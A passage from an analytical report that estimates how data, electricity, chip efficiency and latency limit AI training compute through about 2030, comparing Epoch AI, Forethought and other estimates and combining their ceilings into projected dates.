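Developers can also train on pictures and sound, but counting these alongside text requires converting them into an equivalent number of text tokens. Software turns an image into tokens before a model processes it, and the number varies greatly. Chameleon, a model that handles both text and images, uses 1,024 tokens per image, while a more efficient method uses 32. Each of those 32 is chosen from a smaller vocabulary than a text token, so Epoch AI counted them as equivalent to 22 text tokens. It used this as its central estimate for one image or one second of video, with a range of 2 to 290.

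The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, they add 440 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI rounded to 400 trillion. Public audio that doesn't duplicate video totals 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds. At up to 100 tokens a second, it adds another 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

Estimates for audio also depend heavily on how many tokens represent each second. Indexed podcasts run to about 350 billion seconds, which could yield up to 35 trillion tokens as encoded sound but only about 1 trillion as transcripts, at three tokens a second. The larger figure includes voices, music and background noise. It measures how much a model can process, and nobody knows how much of that improves the model's reasoning or knowledge.

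Epoch AI has published different estimates of how much images, video and audio add to the supply of training data. In an August 2024 study, it wrote that they could plausibly triple the supply and allow training runs ten times larger than text alone would. The study's own central figures only double the supply, from 500 trillion to about 1,000 trillion tokens, which would make the largest run four times as large. A year later, in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI thought these sources might increase the supply tenfold or more.

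Estimates of the amount of video also differ. YouTube receives about 7% of internet traffic. Villalobos and colleagues divided the amount of video on YouTube by that share and concluded that the whole internet might hold a quadrillion tokens of video. Epoch AI cited the same 7% as evidence that the total was not much larger than YouTube alone, and estimated about 220 trillion tokens. Traffic is a poor guide to the amount of stored video, so the 7% is weak evidence for both estimates.

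Video is easier to produce than text. If every camera sensor made in 2020 recorded continuously for a year, the result would be about 2e17 seconds of video, thousands of times what is online now. Astronomy and genomics data amount to about 1e18 tokens, a thousand times the estimates for text, images or video, but most of this is noise or repetition. For example, at most 0.4% of the human genome varies between people, so a second genome adds very little new information.

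### Why the data range is the widest

Most of the width comes from the way tokens convert into compute. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from a 2022 study at DeepMind, which found that it gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. Researchers call it the Chinchilla rule, after the model that DeepMind trained to test it. With D tokens, the best model has D/20 parameters, and at six operations per parameter per token,

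compute = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

For 500 trillion tokens, the rule gives a model with 25 trillion parameters and a training run of 7.5e28 FLOP. Doubling the data also doubles the best model size, so compute rises fourfold.

Epoch AI's range of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens spans a factor of 50, which becomes a factor of 2,500 when converted to FLOP. The published FLOP range, 6e28 to 2e32, spans a factor of about 3,300 because of rounding. Elsewhere, the study gives a range of 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens, which converts to 6.1e28 to 1.6e32 FLOP and rounds to the published range.

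The study's range for chip supply, 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP, is 50-fold, as is its range for effective tokens. But converting tokens into compute squares their range, so the data limit is more uncertain than the chip limit. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the data range covers about five years of growth, while the chip range covers less than two and a half.

The token range is wide mainly because it depends on how many tokens each image or second of video counts as. At 2 tokens each, the world's images and video add only 40 trillion tokens to the 500 trillion of text. At 290 tokens each, they add 5,800 trillion. The total therefore ranges from 540 trillion to 6,300 trillion tokens, a 12-fold difference that multiplies the compute ceiling by about 136.

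The high end also depends on several favourable assumptions holding at once. Epoch AI's example starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6 quadrillion tokens. If this stock doubles by 2030, filtering leaves a fifth of it, and developers train on the remainder ten times, the result is 24 quadrillion effective tokens. Epoch AI produced the actual range by random sampling, so it also reflects many other combinations of assumptions.

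The low end has more support, because the central estimate for text alone, 500 trillion effective tokens, is already above it. Epoch AI's central figures for all sources, with 50% growth by 2030, come to about 1.5 quadrillion tokens, or 7e29 FLOP. The logarithmic midpoint of the published range is about 3.5e30 FLOP, five times higher, so using it as the best guess would overstate what the central assumptions support.

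### Training on more than 20 tokens per parameter

The Chinchilla rule minimises training compute but doesn't count the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A smaller model takes less compute to run, so a developer that expects many users may train a smaller one on more data, which researchers call overtraining. If a developer uses r tokens per parameter, a dataset of D tokens supports 6 × D²/r of training compute. The table shows the effect for 500 trillion tokens.

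| Tokens per parameter | Overtraining | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 25 trillion | 7.5e28 FLOP |
| 100 | 5 times | 5 trillion | 1.5e28 FLOP |
| 200 | 10 times | 2.5 trillion | 7.5e27 FLOP |
| 2,000 | 100 times | 250 billion | 7.5e26 FLOP |

Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter. For the 8-billion-parameter version, it used almost 100 times the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Larger models usually stay closer to that ratio because overtraining them costs more. Meta used 4e25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, which implies about 40 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues considered fivefold overtraining a reasonable assumption for future frontier models, and calculated that it would exhaust the stock of text a year earlier, in 2027.

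Growth rates suggest that overtraining has been increasing. If training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year and developers keep the same ratio of tokens to parameters, datasets should grow by a factor of 2 to 2.2 a year. Epoch AI reported that they grow by a factor of 2.7, which implies that the ratio is rising by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 1.8 each year. This inference is rough because the compute and dataset trends cover different models and periods.

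Many recent models are also sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. A sparse model performs fewer operations on the same data, so at typical levels of sparsity the data could run out at a tenth of the compute or less. Scaling rules for these models are less certain, and Epoch AI left both sparsity and overtraining out of its range. Fivefold overtraining alone would lower the range to between 1.2e28 and 4e31 FLOP without narrowing it.

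Developers short of data can do the opposite and train a larger model on the same tokens. The Chinchilla study describes a model's avoidable error, with N parameters and D tokens, as

error = A/N^a + B/D^b

where A, B, a and b are positive constants fitted to experiments. If D stays fixed, adding parameters shrinks only the first term, so the error falls towards a floor set by the data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with 300 trillion tokens, undertraining could eventually achieve what a further hundredfold increase in compute would achieve with unlimited data. It would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to get there, and progress would slow along the way. They thought this could sustain scaling for another three to six years. The data ceiling is therefore the level at which extra compute starts to become less useful, whereas a shortage of chips or electricity limits how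 much computing can take place at all.

### Data that models generate

Developers can also use AI models to write training data, known as synthetic data. Models can produce enough of it. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

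Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer. A developer can generate many solutions to a programming problem, run tests on each and keep those that pass. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry entirely on synthetic data to solve olympiad geometry problems. Its earlier system, AlphaZero, learned board games by playing against itself. For essays or history, another AI model usually has to check the answer, and it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it.

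Repeatedly training models on their own output can also make them worse. Rare facts and unusual phrasing disappear and the text becomes more uniform, which researchers call model collapse. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Filtering the synthetic text helps too, but if the filter is imperfect, generating more candidates eventually stops improving the data.

Epoch AI estimated how much compute it would take to use synthetic data for an entire training run. Suppose a developer has a model with N parameters and wants to train a new one with ten times the compute. The old model normally uses 2N operations to generate a token. Having it reason step by step raises this to 20N, but improves its output to about the level of the new model. Under the Chinchilla rule, the new model has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters, so training it on each token takes 6 × 3.2N, or about 19N, operations.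 Generating the data would therefore take about as much compute as training on it.

If that is right, an electricity supply that could support a run of 2e29 FLOP would leave 1e29 FLOP for training on synthetic data. With compute growing 5 times a year, developers would make up the difference in about five months. Generating text would take more chip time than training with the same number of FLOP, because it uses chips less fully. Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative and noted that nobody had yet shown such a method working at scale in frontier pretraining. It excluded synthetic data from its final range.

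Reinforcement learning has since let developers turn a small amount of human data into a large training run. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the reasoning model R1 in 2025. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that R1's reinforcement learning used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers. The model's attempts at those problems produced trillions of tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many. Epoch AI concluded that compute could keep growing while the supply of human data grew much more slowly.

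The squared relation describes a model learning from existing text. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, where a developer can use more compute on the same problems by sampling more attempts. The limit there is the supply of problems that are hard enough to teach the model something but still have answers a computer can check.

### Whether a fixed stock is still the right model

Researchers still disagree about how far generated data can replace human data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, suggests that AI developers might overcome a shortage of high-quality data "relatively smoothly" by training models on data from the models' own interactions with simulations and the real world. The report also mentions recent AI systems that wrote hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.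 This shows that models can produce checkable research-level work, at least in mathematics, but not that training on such work improves a model in other subjects.

*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) argues that the real shortage is of outside sources to confirm that text is true, not of tokens. It says that models can generate unlimited text, but that the text drifts away from reality without such confirmation. The paper proposes that AI agents learn from commercial systems, where a payment clears or a shipment arrives. This feedback is also limited, because if each step of a task is 90% reliable, only 53% of six-step tasks succeed. The paper proposes experiments to test whether commercial data works better than simulation but reports no results. Ding and Wang work at Alibaba, which runs large trading platforms and could benefit if others accepted the argument.

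Human text remains important because models acquire most of their general knowledge from it, and the text they generate tends to repeat what they have already learned. Epoch AI cited early evidence that reinforcement learning may mostly strengthen abilities a model already has, while learning from a larger model's output can add new ones. If that holds, developers will still need new human data or observations of the world, and a limited stock of text will restrict what models can learn.

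However, reaching a given level of performance takes less and less human data. The compute required falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year as training methods improve, and Villalobos and colleagues thought part of this came from learning more from the same data. They expected such improvements, together with synthetic data and other media, to overcome the shortage. Their 2022 stock estimate had already proved too low because it excluded text that developers found uses for.

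A forecaster can apply the limit on existing data only to pretraining and count generated data as part of the compute used. A pretraining run of 2e29 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would need about 820 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 750 trillion effective tokens of web text that Epoch AI's central figures imply for 2030. If half of that compute went to reinforcement learning instead, pretraining would need only about 580 trillion tokens, and web text would be enough. But if the model were overtrained fivefold, at 100 tokens per parameter, pretraining with that half would need 1.3 quadrillion tokens, and the developer would have to get more than 500 trillion of them from images, video or synthetic text.

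## Why conservative and first-order estimates diverge

Estimates of how much computing AI could eventually do differ by ten orders of magnitude or more, mainly because forecasters are asking different questions. A conservative estimate projects how much compute existing plans and trends would deliver by a stated date. For a first-order estimate, the forecaster multiplies the total amount of a resource by a few round factors to find how much compute it could support, ignoring construction times, permits and competing buyers.

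Epoch AI's electricity estimate of August 2024 is conservative in this sense. It projects that power for US AI data centres will grow from 3 GW to about 30 GW by 2030. Some estimates mix the two approaches. For example, the upper bound that allocates every advanced TSMC wafer to AI is based on the company's expected capacity but ignores its other customers.

### Forethought's estimate of the energy AI could use

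*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* is a first-order estimate. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published it in March 2025 as a "rough research note". The note estimates how far progress could go if AI systems took over improving software, designing chips and building factories, setting aside human constraints such as regulation.

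The energy calculation starts with AI's share of the world's electricity. Data centres used 1% to 1.5% of the total, and AI accounted for 10% to 20% of that, so AI used 0.1% to 0.3%. Forethought supposed that this share could perhaps rise 100-fold, to 10% to 30%. It also estimated that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture by a factor of 3,000. Together, these two increases would multiply the energy available to AI by 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the energy the Sun emits, with collectors in space, would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

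The factor of 3,000 is close to the most that sunlight on Earth could provide. The world generates about 3.4 terawatts (TW) of electricity on average, and 3,000 times that is about 10,000 TW. Roughly 90,000 TW of sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. To generate 10,000 TW, solar panels that convert a quarter of the sunlight they receive into electricity would have to cover nearly half the planet, which is more than its total land area.

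AI has already used some of the room for growth that Forethought calculated. Storrow (2026), in *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*, reports that data centres used nearly 2% of the world's electricity in 2025. The research firm Gartner, cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*, estimated that AI servers used 95 TWh in 2025 and forecast 175 TWh for 2026. Those amounts are about 0.3% and 0.6% of world electricity, and a rise from 0.6% to 30% would be only 50-fold. The limit itself hasn't changed, so a first-order estimate stays accurate for longer in terawatts than as a multiple of current use.

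### Landauer's limit and the efficiency of chips

To turn energy into computation, Forethought also needed the largest number of operations a chip could perform per joule. It used Landauer's limit, a consequence of the second law of thermodynamics. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Before erasure, a memory cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. The cell has become more orderly, so its surroundings must become less orderly by at least as much, which they do by absorbing heat.

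At 300 kelvin (27°C), erasing a bit takes at least 2.9e-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3e20 bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives 4e-21 joules, apparently because it leaves out the factor of ln 2. The difference is too small to matter here.

Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because the result contains less information than the inputs. An operation at 8-bit precision takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it loses 8 bits. Forethought allowed a little more for intermediate steps and rounded the total to 10 bit erasures per FLOP, which gives a limit of 3e19 FLOP per joule. It estimated that chips of the time achieved about 1e13 FLOP per joule, so efficiency could improve 3-million-fold, or by 6.5 orders of magnitude, which its summary rounds to six.

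The starting figure of 1e13 FLOP per joule is reasonable for the newest chips. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) cites about 1.6e16 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision for Nvidia's R200, which draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. That is 7e12 to 9e12 FLOP per joule.

The assumption of 10 erasures is at the optimistic end. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that an operation of N-bit precision loses N bits in an ideal design and, more realistically, N log N bits. At 8-bit precision, using base-2 logarithms, that is 8 to 24 bits. A participant in a forum discussion of *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* tried a million erasures per FLOP, which would leave only about three orders of magnitude between a games console and the limit, but thought that figure seemed excessive.

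A bigger uncertainty is whether any practical chip could operate near Landauer's limit. For CMOS, the transistor technology in today's processors, Ho and colleagues estimated that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, and that even an efficient chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy, probably more than the transistors themselves use in modern chips.

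After including both, they arrived at a central estimate of 4.7e15 FLOP per joule for the limit at 4-bit precision. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues assume that energy use rises with the square of the number of bits, which gives 2.9e14 FLOP per joule at 16-bit precision, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. Their stated range of 50 to 1,000 times covers roughly one standard deviation on either side of the centre, so under their model there is about a one-in-three chance that the limit lies outside it.

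Forethought used this work to estimate that the current chip paradigm could improve by about two orders of magnitude. The other four orders of magnitude therefore depend on a technology that replaces CMOS. Reversible computing could in principle go further. Its circuits keep enough information to run a calculation backwards, so they can avoid erasing bits and producing the heat that comes with erasure. The limit of 3e19 FLOP per joule therefore applies only to ordinary, irreversible computing.

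Before rounding, the gains in energy and chip efficiency multiply to about 9e11, or nearly 12 orders of magnitude, while Forethought's rounded figures add up to 11. Its total of 23 orders of magnitude for Earth includes another 12 for better software, which makes each operation more useful but doesn't increase the number of operations.

### Four sources of the gap

The table compares Forethought's limits on Earth with Epoch AI's central figures for 2030. Epoch AI's 30 GW is assumed to run at full load all year.

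| Source of the gap | Epoch AI, US in 2030 | Forethought, undated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival uses: AI's share of electricity | 6% | 10–30% | 1.6–5 |
| Access: the area supplying AI | United States, 477 GW | World, 3,400 GW | 7 |
| Time horizon: energy supply | Roughly today's | 3,000 times today's | 3,000 |
| Technology: FLOP per joule | 4.7e12 | 3e19 | 6 million |

The ratios multiply to between 200 billion and 700 billion, or 11 to 12 orders of magnitude. Technology accounts for nearly seven of these and new energy supply for about three and a half. Access and competing uses, which dominate disputes about grid connections, account for only one to one and a half. But they matter most for a forecast to 2030, because nobody can increase the world's energy supply 3,000-fold by then.

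The estimates in the technology row also differ because Epoch AI's is for 2030, while Forethought's could take decades to reach. Chips improving by 1.28 times a year from Epoch AI's 2030 level would need about 60 years to reach 3e19 FLOP per joule. AI's power supply would grow tenfold between 2023 and 2030 at Epoch AI's rate of 47% a year, and a 300,000-fold increase would take about 33 years at the same rate. A forecaster could accept both estimates and treat Epoch AI's as the first few years of the path towards Forethought's.

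Nobody knows how long the whole path would take. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that, if AI supplied abundant cognitive labour, robots that can build more robots could double in number in about a year using current physical technology. An energy supply would take about 12 years to grow 3,000-fold if it doubled every year, and about 270 years if it grew 3% a year.

### One percent of the world's electricity

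In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, made a first-order estimate of how many AI systems with mind-like traits future chips could run. He assumed that AI would use a much smaller share of electricity, 1% of a world total of 30,000 TWh a year, and that each chip would draw 700 watts.

One percent is 300 TWh a year, or 34 GW on average, enough to run 49 million chips. At the 16-bit speed that Shiller lists for Nvidia's B100, they would perform 1.7e23 FLOP/s, in line with his rounded ceiling of about 1e23.

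The 700 watts cover only the chip, and Shiller notes that he ignored cooling. An H100 needs 1,700 watts once the rest of the facility is included. Using 1,700 watts lowers his ceiling from 1e23 to about 4e22 FLOP/s and reduces the number of chips to 20 million. Manufacturers had already sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so the corrected ceiling roughly equals the computing capacity that existed when his paper appeared in January 2026.

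That same month, Epoch AI estimated that all AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW of capacity. That figure is capacity at full load, whereas Shiller's 34 GW, or 1% of world electricity use, is average consumption. Many chips were idle, lightly used or not yet installed. Gartner's 95 TWh for 2025 is an average of only 11 GW, and its forecast for 2026 is an average of 20 GW. If data centres drew 60% of their capacity on average, using 1% of world electricity would require 57 GW of capacity. AI had therefore not yet reached 1% of consumption, although someone comparing 30 GW directly with 34 GW might conclude that it nearly had.

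Shiller did not regard 1% as a firm limit. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $60 billion a year, less than the roughly $100 billion that he says buyers spent on cutting-edge hardware in 2025. He thought suppliers might provide enough power for 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP/s even if processors did not become much more efficient. Reaching 1e24 FLOP/s would take about 10% of world electricity at 700 watts per chip, or 24% at 1,700 watts.

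His longer projections show how quickly different assumptions about growth make estimates diverge. In the "highly conservative" scenario, chip designs, prices and production stop improving. In the "highly optimistic" one, computing power per dollar rises 512-fold and annual spending on AI chips reaches about $5 trillion. The scenarios differ 14-fold in 2030 and 30,000-fold by 2050, when they range from 1e23 to 3e27 FLOP/s.

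Shiller built these scenarios from chip production and prices, so they can require more electricity than is available. At 16-bit precision, chips at the central CMOS limit would need about 11 TW, three times the world's present electricity output, to perform 3e27 FLOP/s. The highest scenario therefore requires far more power, lower precision or a new kind of chip.

### When a low estimate is cautious

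Whether a low ceiling is cautious depends on what the forecaster uses it for. Epoch AI argued that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. If it underestimated the power supply, the run would be easier than it thought and the claim would still hold. Leaving out power plants that nobody had planned was therefore cautious.

The same omission is risky for someone preparing for rapid AI progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that some preparations must begin before then. A government that relied on a low ceiling could conclude that it had several more years to write laws or build institutions. It would be safer to plan for the highest level of compute that is reasonably likely.

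Epoch AI's range for distributed training is 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. The low end is the cautious figure for claiming that developers will have enough power, and the high end is the cautious figure for preparation. A forecaster who reports only one end and calls it conservative has chosen between these purposes for the reader.

A high ceiling is a cautious assumption only for some purposes. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that distant physical limits would give AI progress more time to accelerate and so allow a higher top speed. Anyone deciding how much to prepare has reason to take that possibility seriously. But when arguing that progress will become extremely fast, it is more cautious to assume a lower ceiling, because a high one supports the conclusion.

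"Conservative" can also describe a reduced upper bound. Europe 2031 halved its EUV-based limit on new AI computing and called the result a "conservative upper bound". The lower limit is a stricter test of the scenario's own forecast, but would be a poor safety margin for a country worried about how much computing its rivals might acquire. "Probably too low" or "probably too high" would be clearer labels than "conservative".

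### The case for each estimate

The main advantage of a conservative estimate is that people can check it. Its inputs are construction plans, supply contracts and growth forecasts, each with a date, so readers can later see which proved wrong. It is also more useful than a first-order estimate for the next few years, when supply is largely fixed.

Conservative estimates can be too low because suppliers plan for the demand they expect and may supply more if buyers offer more money. US AI capacity had probably reached about twice the level of Epoch AI's 2024 path by early 2026. But projects can also run late, so a conservative estimate isn't a guaranteed minimum.

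First-order estimates don't depend on anyone's plans, and they can show that a trend must eventually end. Ho and colleagues calculated that all the primary energy the world used in 2021 could support a year-long training run of about 1e35 FLOP, based on their central estimate of the efficiency limit for 16-bit CMOS chips. If training compute grew fivefold each year from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, it would reach that size in about 12 years, around 2037. The trend could continue after that only with more energy, lower precision or a different kind of chip.

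But a limit this high is little help in estimating what will happen by 2030, and the round factors behind it can be far off. Forethought's figure of 10% to 30% of electricity is a guess about how much society might allow AI to use. Its companion paper calls such totals "very rough" and says regulation or diminishing returns could slow progress long before physical limits do.

Growth can also slow as it approaches a physical limit. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes a limit on how much heat computers can release. If Q is the amount of installed computing power and L is the heat limit in the same units, the usable amount is

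Q / (1 + Q/L)

Under this formula, 9% of the computing power is unusable when Q is a tenth of L, and half is unusable when Q equals L. Developers would therefore get less and less from new hardware well before they reached the ceiling.

### Reporting nested ranges

A forecaster can report conservative and first-order estimates together as nested ranges, each with the conditions it requires. The table gives these ranges for all AI computing in one year, not for a single training run, under the assumption of 8-bit arithmetic at full speed.

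| Conditions | Power for AI | FLOP per joule | FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US supply on trend for 2030 | 12–134 GW | 4.7e12 | 2e30–2e31 |
| 10–30% of today's world electricity, same chips | 340–1,030 GW | 4.7e12 | 5e31–1.5e32 |
| Same electricity, chips at the central CMOS limit | 340–1,030 GW | 1.2e15 | 1.3e34–3.9e34 |
| 3,000 times as much electricity, chips at Landauer's limit | 1,000–3,000 TW | 3e19 | 1e42–3e42 |

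The range in the first row comes from total US data-centre capacity growing 10% to 30% a year while other uses grow 8%. The last two rows exclude cooling and other overheads, which the first two include.

Each row suits a different decision. An investor assessing a training run for 2030 would use the first row. A government asking how much AI computing a national emergency programme could support would also need something like the second, and an estimate of how quickly it could divert the electricity and obtain the chips. The third helps in judging whether growth could continue for a few more decades without a new kind of chip. The fourth helps only with questions about the very long run.

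The outer rows describe what could happen under conditions that may take decades to arrive or may never arrive. The calculation assigns no probability to those conditions, so these rows are not the upper tail of a forecast for 2030. Averaging the four rows on a logarithmic scale would give about 7e34 FLOP a year, which matches none of them and depends mostly on the decision to include Landauer's limit.

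## Combining the ceilings and dating the first to bind

A training run needs electricity, chips and data at the same time, so it can't be larger than the lowest of the separate ceilings allows:

largest feasible run = min(power ceiling, chip ceiling, data ceiling, latency ceiling)

If power would allow 2e29 FLOP and chips would allow 9e29, the limit is 2e29, and more chips would not raise it.

When resources can replace each other, the highest ceiling applies instead of the lowest. In Epoch AI's August 2024 model, a developer can train on one campus or across many sites. Training across many sites needs both power and fast connections, so the model uses the lower of those two limits. It then takes the higher of that result and the largest run possible on one campus, because the developer would choose whichever option allows the larger run.

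### Why the combined ceiling is lower than any single one

Suppose two independent ceilings each have a 50% chance of being above 2e29 FLOP. The chance that both are above it is only 25%, so the median of the lower one must be below 2e29. With four such ceilings, the chance falls to about 6%. For independent ceilings, the general rule is

P(all ceilings ≥ x) = P(power ≥ x) × P(chips ≥ x) × P(data ≥ x) × P(latency ≥ x)

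The table applies this rule to Epoch AI's four published 80% intervals for 2030. It is a hand calculation, not output from Epoch AI's model. It treats each interval as a lognormal distribution around its geometric midpoint and assumes that the four ceilings are independent.

| Ceiling | 80% interval (FLOP) | Midpoint | Chance it allows 2e29 | Chance it is the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28–2e30 | 2e29 | 50% | 59% |
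| Chips | 1e29–5e30 | 7e29 | 80% | 23% |
| Data | 6e28–2e32 | 3.5e30 | 82% | 17% |
| Latency | 3e30–1e32 | 1.7e31 | Over 99% | Under 1% |

Multiplying the chances that each resource allows 2e29 FLOP gives about one in three. The combined ceiling has a median of about 1e29 FLOP, half the midpoint of the power ceiling, and an 80% interval from about 1.2e28 to 6e29 FLOP.

Data is the lowest ceiling in about one case in six, even though its midpoint is 17 times the midpoint for power. Its range is so wide that its low end is below the low end for chips. A forecaster who compared only the midpoints would miss this risk.

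Removing the power limit would raise the combined median only from 1e29 to about 3.7e29, because chips or data would then become the limit. Removing the chip limit or the data limit alone would raise it to no more than 1.4e29.

Epoch AI called a run of 2e29 FLOP "likely" to be feasible by 2030. That is twice the median from the hand calculation and equal to the midpoint for power alone. Starting from a run of 5e25 FLOP, growth of 4 times a year would also reach 2e29 FLOP in six years.

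A one-in-three chance is hard to call likely. But Epoch AI meant its supply estimates to be conservative, and it thought the power industry could add about 100 GW if it planned three to five years ahead. Without the power ceiling, the chance that the other three all allow 2e29 is about 65%. Calling 2e29 likely therefore assumes that developers can get more electricity than the estimate includes.

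### How latency limits a run

Latency limits a training run through the number of steps that must happen one after another:

minimum training time = latency per layer × number of layers × number of batches

Epoch AI estimated the latency per layer from measurements on existing chips. A matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, takes at least 4.5 microseconds on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. Sharing the result among chips in the same server takes another 9.2, for a total of 13.7. Each layer performs four multiplications in sequence, and data passes through every layer twice, once forwards to produce an output and once backwards to work out corrections. That makes eight multiplications per layer, which take 110 microseconds including the sharing.

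At a slightly higher 120 microseconds, the largest model a developer could train in nine months has about 700 trillion parameters. Under the study's scaling assumptions, it has roughly 900 layers and needs about 230 million batches of 60 million tokens each. Multiplying the number of layers by the number of batches and by 120 microseconds gives 2.5e7 seconds, a little over nine months.

A cluster large enough for such a run also has to pass results between servers. Epoch AI estimated that doing so with 300 million H100s would raise the latency to 400 microseconds per layer. Under the same assumptions, doubling the latency cuts the largest run to about a third of its size, and so does halving the training time. An increase from 120 to 400 microseconds would therefore lower the ceiling from 6e31 to about 9e30 FLOP, close to the 7e30 Epoch AI obtained from a fuller calculation.

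Engineers can raise this ceiling by putting more chips in each server, connecting servers more directly or designing models with fewer layers. Meta modified its communication software for Llama 3.1 and said the change saved tens of microseconds. If developers can also increase the batch size in proportion to the cube root of the model's size, the ceiling rises about tenfold, but nobody has shown that this works at such a scale.

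### Ceilings that rise and fall together

The four ceilings are probably not independent, because an investment boom or slump would change spending on both power plants and chip factories. If the ceilings moved together perfectly, each would always be at the same percentile of its own range. The chance that all four allow 2e29 would then equal the lowest individual chance, which is 50% for power, so the median of the combined ceiling would be 2e29.

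Epoch AI set correlations between the inputs to its model, not between the ceilings. It used a Gaussian copula, in which the simulation draws correlated numbers from bell curves, converts each number to a percentile, and looks up the value at that percentile in the input's distribution. Epoch AI specified each correlation as a rank correlation, which is +1 if two quantities always rise together and −1 if one always falls when the other rises.

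Growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production have a correlation of +0.5, because heavy investment in chips would probably bring investment in power. The stocks of text and images online have a correlation of +0.7. The length of a training run and the improvement in chip efficiency have a correlation of −0.7, because developers gain less by waiting for new chips when chips improve slowly, and so can train for longer. This negative correlation narrows the range of compute, since longer runs partly make up for less efficient chips.

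The power and chip ceilings are also related because Epoch AI calculated both with the same run length and the same share of resources for one run. The correlation between the two ceilings is roughly 0.55, estimated from the published ranges. That estimate includes the study's correlations of +0.5 between run length and the growth of power and chip production, which probably have the wrong sign. Making them negative would reduce the estimate to about 0.15.

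The choice of correlation between power and chips hardly changes the combined result. The chance that all four ceilings allow 2e29 is 34% with a correlation of 0.15 and 38% with 0.55. Even a perfect correlation would raise it only to 41%, because data could still be the limit.

### From a ceiling to a date

If training compute grows by a constant factor each year, the time until it reaches a fixed ceiling is

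years to the ceiling = ln(ceiling ÷ present level) ÷ ln(growth factor)

A ceiling of 2e29 FLOP is 400 times the training compute of Grok 4 (5e26 FLOP, July 2025). If training compute grows 4x a year, the largest runs would reach the ceiling in ln 400 ÷ ln 4 = 4.3 years, in late 2029. At 5x a year, they would reach it in 3.7 years, in spring 2029.

The date when a ceiling binds is not very sensitive to errors in the present level of compute. Rough figures for 2026 put the largest run at about 1e27 FLOP, while the long-term trend implies at least 3e27. If compute grows 4 times a year, this threefold difference changes the date by less than ten months.

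The same formula converts the width of a range into years.

| Ceiling | Top of range ÷ bottom | Years at 4 times a year | Years at 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 33 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Chips | 50 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Power | 100 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Data | 3,300 | 5.9 | 11.7 |

Slower growth delays the date and also makes it harder to predict.

### When the ceiling is also rising

Epoch AI's ranges describe 2030, and supply will be lower before then and probably higher afterwards. If the ceiling itself grows by a constant factor, the formula becomes

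years to the ceiling = ln(present ceiling ÷ present level) ÷ ln(growth of compute ÷ growth of ceiling)

If the ceiling grows as fast as training compute or faster, compute never reaches it.

On the central assumptions of the 2024 study, US data centres had about 5.4 GW of power for AI in mid-2025. A single training run using 26% of that, or 1.4 GW, could have reached about 1e28 FLOP, 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The study projected that AI's power supply would grow 47% a year and chip efficiency 28%, so the ceiling would rise by a factor of 1.88 each year.

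The table shows when training runs would reach this rising ceiling, counting from July 2025. AI would have 12 GW of power in 2030 at the low growth rate and 134 GW at the high one.

| Annual growth in AI's power supply | Annual growth of the ceiling | Compute grows 4 times a year | Compute grows 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.61 times | 3.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 47% | 1.88 times | 4.0 years | 3.1 years |
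| 88% | 2.41 times | 5.9 years | 4.1 years |

If compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, the ceiling binds in August 2028 in the central case. This is more than half a year earlier than with a fixed ceiling of 2e29, because the fixed version assumes that developers can already use the power supply of 2030. After reaching the ceiling, runs could still grow by a factor of 1.88 a year along with supply.

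The dates are sensitive to newer evidence. If AI's power supply was twice as large as the study projected, as figures for early 2026 suggest, the central date at growth of 4 times a year would be 11 months later. If one run can use only 10% of the supply instead of 26%, that date would be 15 months earlier.

### Growing faster than supply by taking a larger share

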